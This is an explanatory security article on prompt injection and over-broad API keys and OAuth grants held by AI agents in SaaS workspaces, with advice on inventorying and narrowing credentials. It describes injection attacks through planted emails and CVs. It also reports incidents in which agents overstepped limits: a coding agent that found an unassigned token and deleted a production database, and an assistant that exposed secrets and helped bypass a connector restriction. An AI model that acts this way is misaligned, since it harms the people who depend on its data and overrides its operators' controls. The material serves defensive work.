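# Prompt injection and compromised AI agents in SaaS workspaces with broad API keys

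## How an AI agent inherits the permissions of its key

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to their SaaS workspaces, which are accounts on online services such as Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Slack, GitHub or Salesforce that hold their mail, files, chat, code and customer records. Software called a connector links the agent to the workspace, and many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. The connector sends a credential, either an API key or an OAuth token, with each request, and the service uses the credential to decide whether to allow the request.

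Security engineers have long advised giving a program only the permissions its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. This advice is hard to follow with agents because their value lies in flexible work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that this tempts developers to hand over a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. The agent then holds a broad credential, one that permits much more than the job needs. If an attacker takes over the agent or its credential, the blast radius is everything the attacker could then read, change, delete or reach next.

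Suppose a 200-person company's support team uses an agent to sort its email. The agent reads each new message, looks up the sender in the customer database, adds a label such as "refund" or "bug report", and moves the message to the right queue. It only needs to read, label, and move messages in one mailbox and look up one customer at a time. But whoever set it up was in a hurry and gave it an OAuth grant for the company's mail and files and an API key for the whole customer database.

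### API keys and OAuth grants

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that other programs can make to a service. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with those requests. In the example, an administrator creates the key on a settings page of the customer database and pastes it into the agent's configuration. Surapani and colleagues class such keys as bearer secrets, which means that any program that has the key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. They add that a key typically covers a whole account or endpoint and stays valid until someone revokes it by hand.

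OAuth replaced something worse. Before it, an application that wanted a user's photos or mail had to store the user's password, as Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, recounts in the standard itself. The application got the whole account for an unlimited time, and the user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too. OAuth puts a token in the password's place, with a stated range of permissions (its scopes) and a lifetime. For the support agent's access to mail, the usual sequence runs like this:

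1. The agent's software sends an employee's browser to the workspace provider's authorization server, with a list of the scopes it wants. In Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application*, for example, `Calendars.Read` stands for reading a user's calendar and `Mail.Send` for sending mail as that user.
2. The employee signs in there and sees a consent screen, which lists the requested permissions and the application's publisher. The password never reaches the agent's software.
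3. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back with a short-lived code that works once. The agent's software identifies itself and exchanges the code for an access token, often with a refresh token as well.
4. The software calls the mail API and includes the access token in the request. The mail service checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the requested resource. Then it does what the request asks.
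5. When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The employee need not be there.

An employee approves access once, on the consent screen, and the agent may keep making calls under that approval for months. The employee doesn't get to review individual calls after that.

An OAuth token usually has narrower permissions than an API key and expires sooner, but until then it tends to work in much the same way. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that any party in possession can use. Hardt's standard provides no method for the service to check that the client presenting a token is the one that received it. Refresh tokens are better protected, because the authorization server must check that the right client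 is presenting one whenever it can authenticate the client. Some access tokens also require the caller to prove control of a cryptographic key, which makes a copied token much less useful to a thief. Surapani and colleagues point out that this proof identifies the caller but does not establish whether the model chose the call for a purpose that anyone authorised.

### One user's access and the whole organisation's

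How much data a permission covers depends on the type of access as well as the permission's name. Microsoft distinguishes delegated access, in which an application acts for a signed-in user, from app-only access, in which it acts as itself with no user present. `Files.Read.All` lets an application read the files the user can open if it is granted as a delegated permission, but any file in the tenant (Microsoft's word for an organisation's account) if it is granted as an application permission. Users can generally consent to delegated access to their own data, but many of the more powerful delegated permissions need an administrator's consent, and application permissions usually do too.

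App-only access in OAuth typically skips the employee's part of the sequence. The software presents its own credentials to the authorization server and receives an access token under a prior arrangement.

In Google Workspace, domain-wide delegation lets an administrator authorise a service account (an account belonging to a program) to reach users' data without asking the users. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* warns that scopes limit the types of data such an account can reach but not which users it can impersonate. Google advises administrators to avoid domain-wide delegation wherever ordinary consent would do.

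If a support clerk consents to delegated access, the support agent can reach the clerk's mail and any files colleagues have shared with the clerk. If an administrator instead approves application access to mail, the agent can reach 200 mailboxes, including those of the payroll officer and the chief executive, even though it only needs to label messages in one. Delegated access can also be broad, since a grant from the finance director extends to everything the director can open.

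### The inheritance argument

Giving an agent a narrow task does not limit the permissions of its API key. Anyone who can steer the agent can use those permissions. The argument for this rests on three premises, each of which can be false in a particular deployment.

Under Hardt's standard, the service must check that the token is valid, unexpired and wide enough in scope, but not why the request was made. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, distinguish between an operator, which is a type of action such as a bank transfer, and its operands, which are details such as the amount and the recipient. OAuth scopes govern operators, so a user who wants to send Bob 100 dollars has to grant permission for transfers of any amount to any recipient. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the approved operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and every such call passed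 the scope check. Likewise, in the customer database example, a lookup of the person who has just written in and a lookup of an unrelated customer arrive with the same key and in the same format.

Services check more than the key. With delegated access, for instance, they also apply the user's own permissions. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a grant include details such as an amount. Sharma and colleagues doubt that this scales, because each call would need its own approval and people who get many approval requests switch on auto-approve. They also note that some details aren't known when the user consents. For example, the amount meant by "a quarter of my balance" is determined only while the task is running.

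The host software, which runs the agent, gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model chooses a tool and produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host executes the request with the credential attached and returns the result to the model, where it can affect the next choice. The host can hide the key from the model throughout, which helps prevent leaks but does not restrict what the model can have the host do with the key. Companies have given credentials to programs for decades, but as Surapani and colleagues note, a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its actions as it runs. The agent can use only the tools it has, so its tool-limited reach may be much smaller than the authority footprint, the full set of operations that the credential permits.

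Outsiders can influence the choice through prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in content that an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model does. The support agent is more exposed than the recruiter's tool because anyone who knows the support address can send it text, and because it has tools to act with. A sender could ask it to look up other customers and copy their details into a reply.

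The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why developers have not fixed prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can stop this completely with parameterised queries, because a database engine treats commands and data differently and a properly written query keeps them apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's email and the results of earlier calls as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

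Outsiders who can get text in front of an agent can influence the calls it makes with its full credential. For anyone planning a system, David C puts the possible impact of an injection at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This is an upper limit on the damage. It doesn't estimate how often injection succeeds, which depends on the model and the system around it. Defenders can intervene at three points. They can restrict the agent to text written by trusted staff, which gives outsiders little opportunity to influence it. The host can check each proposed call against fixed rules, so that the model doesn't decide alone which calls go through. The service can accept only narrow requests, which limits the harm a bad call can do.

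### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew a form of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) in a directory named SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave that name for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

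Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from the engineers, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse every file name in SYSX, since some users might have legitimate access to files there, and somebody would have to keep updating any list of sensitive files. The engineers did add a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but they soon met applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for writing to it that they could give.

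The support agent is much like the compiler, with its credential corresponding to the licence and the incoming email to the file name. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes prompt injection as the same classic problem, triggered by the content the agent was asked to read.

An AI agent differs from Hardy's compiler in ways that mostly make the problem worse. Surapani and colleagues name three: the agent's decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on its prompt; its authority comes through a chain of people, companies and programs; and the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas Hardy's user had to name a file openly in a command. A further difference is that the compiler had separate routines for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could in principle attach the right authority to each. An agent has no separate routine for requests that came from an email.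 *Silent Egress* (2026) therefore describes the agent as confused about what its principal (the party it acts for) intended, rather than about whom it is serving, as a traditional deputy is.

This weakens Hardy's remedy without making it useless. If the support agent must be able to send replies, then the ability to send mail is exactly what an attacker wants to borrow, and a capability for "the email API" hands it over. A capability for one reply to one customer would be worth far less. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and holds that the classical cure is not available for them. Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about strict capability designs, which in their view would leave untrusted content no unrelated authority to borrow, but they found no agent framework that enforces one from end to end. I don't

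 think these positions conflict: narrow capabilities limit what a confused agent can do, and leave it as easy to confuse as before.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more strictly, requiring that the user giving the command lack a permission that the agent has. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent with access to show everyone's salaries, and the agent answers. This attack needs no prompt injection. It is possible because the agent has organisation-wide access and many people can send it requests. Delegated access largely prevents it, because the application cannot exceed the rights of the signed-in user. An outsider can still use prompt injection to act with that user's rights.

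### Three routes to the same harm

Suppose the customer database has just been copied using the support agent's credentials. A prompt-injected agent could have done this by following instructions planted in an email, even though the company still controlled the agent's software and keys. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

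The agent could also have been compromised, meaning that an attacker controls its software, account or stored credentials. An attacker who has the API key doesn't need the agent or its tools. The attacker can call the database from another machine and use every operation the key permits, even after the company switches the agent off, until someone revokes the key. An injected agent can become a compromised one if it can open a file that contains a key.

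An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The security foundation OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, defines excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as a weakness that permits damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The triggers it lists include ordinary model error, from an ambiguous prompt or a poor model, as well as injection. If a manager asks the support agent to tidy up duplicate customers, it may delete real ones, since its key allows deletion.

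*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that stolen privilege, prompt injection and harmful error share one failure, an agent with too much privilege while running. OWASP's main example supports this. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages, and a malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, an OAuth grant with a read-only scope, or a person who presses "send". Any of these would stop both the injected forwarding and a message sent by accident. Only the read-only scope would help against a thief who has copied the token, because the thief bypasses both the plugin and the person. It is therefore useful to distinguish the three routes even though the harm looks the same.

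### Instructions that forbid misuse

People who set up agents often reply that the key is harmless because the agent has rules to follow. The support agent might have standing instructions never to disclose one customer's data to another, never to delete a record, and to ignore any commands it finds in emails.

Such instructions are worth writing. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank their developer's instructions above other text measurably reduces how often they propose unauthorised actions. The public record also gives the objection some support. In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list, which it describes as drawing on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on a count of raw incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest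 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare.

The objection fails because a rule in the prompt is more text for the model to weigh, and the model is the component under attack. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt is not an enforcement point because the model's compliance is a matter of probability, nobody can verify it against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a decision to allow or refuse. Ibrahim and Li likewise conclude that prompts alone cannot reliably prevent injection once an agent has powerful tools. An attacker can also keep trying, since a support address accepts mail all day. If the support agent's rule held 99 times in 100, and each attempt were independent of the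 others, an attacker who sent 100 differently worded emails would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and real rates vary a great deal.

Even if an agent always obeyed its instructions, they would address only part of the problem. Someone who steals its key can access the customer database with a script that never receives those instructions. When the agent itself makes a mistake, the same model that misread the task also has to recognize that an instruction applies.

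OWASP therefore advises companies to authorize actions in the downstream service, and its 2026 edition advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. For the support agent, this could mean granting access to mail without permission to send it. An email might still cause the agent to try to forward the customer list, but the mail service would refuse the call.

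## Finding the keys and grants that agents can use

A company cannot narrow a credential it does not know about, so the first step is an inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gathered 418 survey responses in January 2026 and reported that 82 per cent of enterprises had unknown AI agents. That figure deserves some caution because Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

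The inventory needs one entry per credential, not per agent, since an agent may hold several credentials and several agents may share one. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, in *Securing non-human identities*, compare a credential to a passport, which proves who the traveller is, while a separate visa determines where the traveller may go. An entry should therefore record both the identity that the credential proves and the scopes attached to it. It should also name an owner who can say whether anyone still needs the access, and give the expiry date, the last use and every place that holds a copy. For the support agent, two entries might look like this:

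| | OAuth grant for mail and files | API key for the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of support | None; the administrator who created it has left |
| Identity used | The support clerk who consented | An integration account |
| Scopes | Read, send and delete mail; read and edit files | Read, change and delete every customer record |
| Expiry | Access token: one hour. Refresh token: none | None |
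| Last use | Today | Today |
| Where stored | Agent vendor's servers | Agent's configuration; an old setup script |

The inventory should not contain the secrets themselves, because anyone who stole it could then use the keys it lists. The first few characters are usually enough to recognise a key.

It makes sense to start with the lists administrators already have and finish with the files on employees' computers, which aren't listed anywhere.

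### Third-party applications

In Google Workspace, administrators can find the list of accessed apps under API controls in the Admin console. The list includes each app's number of users and scopes, and administrators can download it as a spreadsheet. An app typically takes 24 to 48 hours to appear. Google shows no scopes for its own apps, and the columns Google describes don't include when an app was last used or who is responsible for it. The list can be long because, by default, employees can sign in to any third-party app and give it any of their data that an administrator has not restricted. The screen for changing an app's access can be misleading because it lists every scope the app has ever requested. The current scopes are under "View details".

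Microsoft 365 records application permissions in Entra ID, the directory of an organisation's users and applications. When a tenant installs an application, Entra ID creates a service principal, a local identity that holds the application's permissions. An administrator can see the permissions there but won't find a description of what the application is for. One product can also create several service principals with slightly different names, which makes them harder to identify.

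In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) ran into these gaps when they tried to compare what Microsoft 365 applications do with the permissions they request. In September 2025 they found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's Marketplace, which publishes descriptions but not the full permissions. They therefore wrote a program that installed applications in a test tenant and read the permissions from the administrator's portal. The program succeeded with 432. They added applications from the Teams and SharePoint stores and 285 from their university's own tenant, which has more than 35,000 users. After removing duplicates, doubtful matches and unusable descriptions, they had both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 applications.

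Some of that shortfall comes from failed installations and from applications that requested no permissions, so the shortfall overstates how much developers hide. But even in the simple case of a Wikipedia application offered in three places, only Teams told the user anything about its permissions.

The 1,069 applications each requested between 1 and 32 permissions, from a vocabulary of more than 300. Nearly half requested modest access to the signed-in user's profile. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than ten permissions. To find unusual requests, Longo and colleagues grouped the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions and ran three anomaly-detection algorithms within each topic. All three flagged the same 139 applications, or 13 per cent.

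The 139 flagged applications are not all over-privileged, because the algorithms flag any unusual permissions, including unusually few or narrow ones. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged applications by hand and report that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, though their own descriptions clearly support this for only four. Those four include a holiday tracker that could edit every calendar in the tenant, a desk-booking tool that could delete any chat message in the organisation, and the project management platform monday.com, which asked for permission to change how every user signs in. Of the other four, one requested too little for its stated purpose, two kept to permissions for a single team or chat, and one had broad access that its function seemed to justify.

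The method also misses excessive permissions that are common within a category. Two notification tools requested permission to read Teams conversations but ranked among the least anomalous because many similar tools request it too. The study therefore gives no reliable rate of over-privilege, but an administrator can still use its approach of comparing similar applications. If one meeting assistant requests access to all files and four similar products do not, that grant is worth checking first. The administrator also has to find out which applications use a language model, since a list of permissions does not show this.

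### Personal access tokens and service accounts

Employees create personal access tokens in their own account settings, often without telling an administrator. GitHub has two kinds, fine-grained tokens and older "classic" tokens. An organisation's owners can list its fine-grained tokens and filter them by last use through GitHub's API. Classic tokens do not appear in that list, but GitHub accepts them for the organisation's resources unless the owners have restricted them. Even if the list is empty, employees may hold dozens of classic tokens, so owners have to ask them what they have created.

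If an organisation on GitHub's enterprise plan enforces single sign-on, employees must authorise classic tokens for that organisation, and the owners can review those authorisations. But GitHub authorises OAuth apps automatically when an employee approves them during a signed-in session, and neither its interface nor its API lists those authorisations. Expiry dates also need recording, because a fine-grained token can last up to a year or have no expiry, and GitHub removes unused personal tokens only after a year.

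Service accounts come next. In Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, agents that run as backend services are the only type that needs an identity of its own, because there is no employee whose access they can borrow. To find these identities, an administrator can look for:

- service principals in Entra ID with application permissions, which can cover the whole tenant;
- Google service accounts with domain-wide delegation;
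- GitHub Apps installed in the organisation, and deploy keys, which belong to a repository instead of a person.

Expiry dates can be misleading. A GitHub App's installation token lasts one hour, but the app can request another for as long as it remains installed, so the inventory entry should describe the installation. It should also name every agent that shares the identity. Token Security points out that when an agent delegates work to others under the same identity, each gets the full set of permissions.

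Agents on employees' own computers usually act under the employee's identity, so the service's logs show their actions as the employee's. The "last use" shown in a console may therefore not reveal whether a person or an agent used the credential.

### Credentials inside no-code agents

Staff in sales or support can now build an agent without writing code, and administrators may never see the credentials they add. Microsoft (2026) describes two common problems in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. A maker (Microsoft's term for someone who builds an agent) can connect a tool with personal credentials, and then everyone who uses the agent acts with the maker's permissions. Makers also paste API keys into an agent's logic while testing and forget to remove them, so anyone who can view the agent's definition can copy the keys.

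Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default and warns makers who change this setting. The Power Platform Inventory shows the owners and usage of existing agents across the organisation. Microsoft's Defender security product also has ready-made searches. One finds hard-coded credentials, another finds published agents that run with their maker's credentials, and others find agents that nobody has used for 30 days or whose owner's account is disabled. Microsoft says that Defender detects all custom agents made in Copilot Studio. Defender does not cover custom GPTs at OpenAI or projects in Anthropic's Claude, so an organisation has to repeat the search on every platform where its employees build agents.

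In *The Agentic Pulse*, Token Security published 2026 figures from its customers' environments that suggest how much such a search might find. Of the "agentic chatbots", its term for chatbots that users have connected to company systems, 65.4 per cent had never been used but still had live access. Of the actions these chatbots could take in outside services, 51 per cent relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Token Security sells a product that these figures help to promote, and companies that buy such a product may not be typical. *The Agentic Pulse* doesn't give the number of customers or agents behind the percentages.

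The explanation for the hard-coded keys is still believable. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that pasting in a key is the fastest way to get a demo working, and that most business users know only passwords and API keys. Products also allow it. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, also research by a vendor, found that administrators can authorise three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot with an API key.

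An abandoned chatbot is less exposed to prompt injection than a busy one because it reads nothing until somebody runs it. But if it is still published, people can still run it, and a thief who copies its key can use the key without the chatbot.

### Credentials held by integration brokers

An integration broker is a company that stores many customers' credentials so that agents can call many services through it. A business can depend on a broker it did not choose if the company that sells its agent chose one.

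In May 2026, the broker Composio suffered a security breach. Composio (2026) told its customers to replace their own keys and to ask their users to revoke the accounts they had connected. Hyperagent, an agent product that used Composio, told affected users in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that the breach had exposed their GitHub tokens. Another agent company, Hatz AI, advised people to revoke API keys they had used with certain integrations, along with any OAuth access for Composio. An employee who had connected GitHub to one of these products might well have had no reason to know Composio's name.

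In the consoles, an OAuth grant may appear under the broker's name with no mention of the agent it serves, so an administrator should search the application lists for known brokers. The service may list an API key, but it cannot show that an employee pasted a copy into a broker's website. The most reliable method is to ask every agent vendor who stores the credentials and which accounts are connected. The administrator should then enter any broker under "where stored".

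### Secrets in files an agent can read

An agent can use some credentials that nobody gave it. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms, discovered this on 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an incident that began during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's API accepted it for every kind of operation, including deletion. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds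 later the production database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

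On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion therefore caused disruption but only a temporary loss of data. Some accounts, such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still report significant data loss.

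Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older API route that the agent called did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

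Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, which made every token "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. But the narrower tokens he describes limit where a holder can act, and he mentions none that would permit only changes to domains, so Crane's complaint about operations seems to stand. Crane also cited Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that the backups only looked unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. The recovery supports him on whether the data survived, but a customer reading the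 documentation had little reason to expect it.

People also disagree about who was to blame. Crane blames Railway's design and Cursor's safety features, since the agent broke its rules against destructive actions. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the security executive Ram Varadarajan asks why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply to sungkhum blames PocketOS for leaving the key in a stray file. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane quotes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused the action.

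No attacker was involved. PocketOS had never assigned the token to the agent, so an inventory compiled from the agent's settings would have missed it. Varadarajan's question applies to credentials that somebody gave the agent, but somebody had only left this one where the agent could reach it. The inventory has to start with every file that the agent's account on the computer can read and every environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to programs, and a common place for keys).

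Agents themselves add to the files that may hold keys. Token Security counts more than ten configuration files per agent on employees' machines. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password or key in it. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 such files in public GitHub repositories, and 2,539 secrets in them. About 2 per cent of the repositories exposed a secret. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of version control, but that protection doesn't carry over when the project is moved to another machine.

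The search should therefore cover the folders that agents create, such as `.claude`, `.cursor` and `.gemini`, as well as chat transcripts, memory files and handover notes. Automatic scanners help, but according to Apiiro they miss a good deal because they look for the distinctive formats of keys. An ordinary password inside a command looks like any other word, so someone also needs to read the saved commands.

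The agent should not be given the job of finding keys, as a case from the security company NordLayer illustrates. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

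In NordLayer's other case, an employee asked an AI assistant for information from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the official MCP connection seemed to block those pages. The employee asked about using an API token instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar suggests that the employee may only have wanted convenience. The token did not exist before this exchange, so an inventory made the day before would have recorded the assistant's access to Confluence as restricted. A company needs to know who can create tokens as well as which tokens exist, and to repeat the search often enough to catch those that employees create to get around restrictions.

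## Working out what a credential permits on each platform

An inventory entry such as "read, send and delete mail" has to be translated into the requests that the service will accept. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives a precise way to do this. For each scope s, M(s) is the set of operations that the service's published tables say s authorises. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its authority footprint is the union of their operations:

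A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

Because this is a union, removing a scope helps only if no remaining scope allows the same operations. Removing `drive.readonly` from a grant that also includes `drive`, which covers everything in a user's Google Drive, does not reduce access. An agent that holds several credentials can do anything that any of them permits.

Google and Microsoft publish machine-readable data on which scopes permit which operations. Google's description of each API lists the scopes that authorise each method, any one of which is enough to call it. Xu collected these lists for 517 APIs with 23,852 methods. Microsoft publishes a file that links 919 permissions to the endpoints of Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs reach mail, files, Teams and the user directory. An administrator can search either source for a scope and collect the operations that accept it.

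An assessment should use the scopes that the user granted, which may be fewer than the application requested. Google returns the granted scopes with the access token, because a user can approve some and decline others. Microsoft's reference pages have tables of the permissions each request needs, but for directory resources Microsoft deliberately leaves out some of the most powerful ones. Anyone who uses those tables to work out what a permission allows will underestimate the omitted ones.

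Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the rating can't replace the list. Xu found two permissions at level 4, one of which reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

These tables describe types of operation but leave out limits on particular data, as Xu acknowledges. "Read a message" is a single method whether the credential opens one mailbox or 200. To estimate damage, an administrator should list each operation with what it acts on, such as "read a message in the payroll officer's mailbox".

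### Footprint and tool-limited reach

Let T be the set of operations that the agent's tools can carry out. The agent's tool-limited reach is A(F) ∩ T, the part of the footprint that also lies in T. An injected agent can do no more than this, while someone who steals the credentials can perform every operation in A(F).

For the support agent, with its OAuth grant for mail and files and its key for the customer database, a simplified list looks like this:

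| Operation | Credentials permit it | Tools expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a message | Yes | Yes |
| Label or move a message | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message | Yes | No |
| Delete a message | Yes | No |
| Read or edit a file | Yes | No |
| Look up one customer | Yes | Yes |
| Change or delete customers | Yes | No |

The footprint has seven entries and the tool-limited reach has three. A planted email could make the agent mislabel messages or look up the wrong customers but not delete them, while a thief with both credentials could delete them.

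T depends on what the tools accept, which may not be clear from their names. A tool called "look up customer" may also allow changes and deletions if it sends the database any query the model writes.

Suppose the company adds a tool that runs code so the agent can produce weekly statistics. The code runs on the machine where the connector stores its credentials. A program written by the model can read the mail token from the configuration file and send a request directly to the mail service, which accepts it even though no mail tool was involved. The same program can do this with the database key. T now includes every operation in A(F), so A(F) ∩ T = A(F), and an injected agent can do all seven things in the table.

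An agent that runs code can also use credentials that nobody assigned to it, as the PocketOS deletion showed. For such an agent, F should include every credential that the code can read.

The two sets stay separate if the host keeps the credentials on another machine and attaches them only to requests from the approved tools. Hiding the token is not enough by itself. Some systems use a proxy that adds the token to outgoing requests from the agent's code. If the proxy adds it to any request addressed to the mail service, the code can do everything the token permits without ever seeing it.

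### Eight services compared

The same six questions are useful for any service. The rows for Slack, GitHub, Salesforce, Notion, Atlassian and Zendesk, and the token lifetimes for Microsoft, describe how these services worked in 2025. These companies often change their permissions, so it is worth checking an entry against the service's settings before relying on it.

| Service | Smallest useful permission | Reading without writing? | Limited to chosen items? | Whose permissions? | Does it expire? | Administrative functions? |
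|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | One type of data, or files the user picks | Yes, but not for picked files | Drive: yes. Gmail: no | The consenting user's; with domain-wide delegation, any user's | Access token: yes. Refresh token: often not | Yes, with administrative scopes |
| Microsoft 365 | One role on one file | Yes | Sites, lists, folders, files, teams, mailboxes | The signed-in user's or the application's own | Access token: about an hour. Application secret: on a set date | Yes, with some blocks for agent identities |
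| Slack | One action in one type of conversation | Yes | Bot token: channels it has joined. User token: no | The bot's or the user's | Not by default | Yes, with `admin` scopes on a user token |
| GitHub | Fine-grained token: one permission on one repository | Fine-grained: yes. Classic: not for private code | Fine-grained: yes. Classic: no | The token's creator's | Optional | Yes, with the relevant permissions |
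| Salesforce | The `api` scope, for all records the user can reach | Only through the user's permissions | Only through the user's permissions | The authorising or integration user's | Refresh token: not by default | Yes, if the user is an administrator |
| Notion | One capability on one page and those below it | Yes | Yes, by page | The integration's own | Internal integration: no | No workspace settings |
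| Atlassian | One action on one type of data | With scopes: yes. Unscoped API token: no | Only through the user's permissions | The user's | API token: within a year | Yes, if the user is an administrator |
| Zendesk | OAuth: reading one type of record | OAuth: yes. API token: no | Only through the user's role | OAuth: the user's. API token: any user's | API token: not by default | Yes, with an API token |

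### Reading without writing

The support agent has to read messages and label them. In Gmail, the `gmail.readonly` scope lets an application view messages, `gmail.send` lets it send them, and `gmail.metadata` lets it see headers and labels but not the body. To label a message, the agent needs `gmail.modify`, which also lets it write and send mail. The `gmail.labels` scope lets it create and manage labels but not attach them to messages. Gmail therefore has no scope that lets an agent label mail without also letting it send mail. The company has to rely on the agent's tools to prevent sending, and someone who steals the credential can bypass those tools.

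In Microsoft 365 the same job needs `Mail.ReadWrite`, which covers creating, reading, changing and deleting messages. Sending them needs a separate permission, `Mail.Send`. Google is stricter about deletion. `gmail.modify` does not let an application permanently delete messages without going through the trash. Only the full scope, `https://mail.google.com/`, allows that, and Google tells developers to request it only for that purpose. A company may therefore prefer Microsoft's permission if it worries most about leaks, or Google's if it worries most about lost mail.

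Permissions with `ReadWrite` in their names are worth checking carefully throughout Microsoft 365, because in Microsoft's naming pattern the word covers reading, creating, updating and deleting. An agent given such a permission to correct one field in a record will often be able to delete the record too.

Slack has separate scopes for reading a public channel's messages (`channels:history`) and posting (`chat:write`). Notion lets an administrator turn reading, inserting and updating on or off for each integration. In Jira, Atlassian's service for tracking work, an OAuth grant can include `read:jira-work` without `write:jira-work`.

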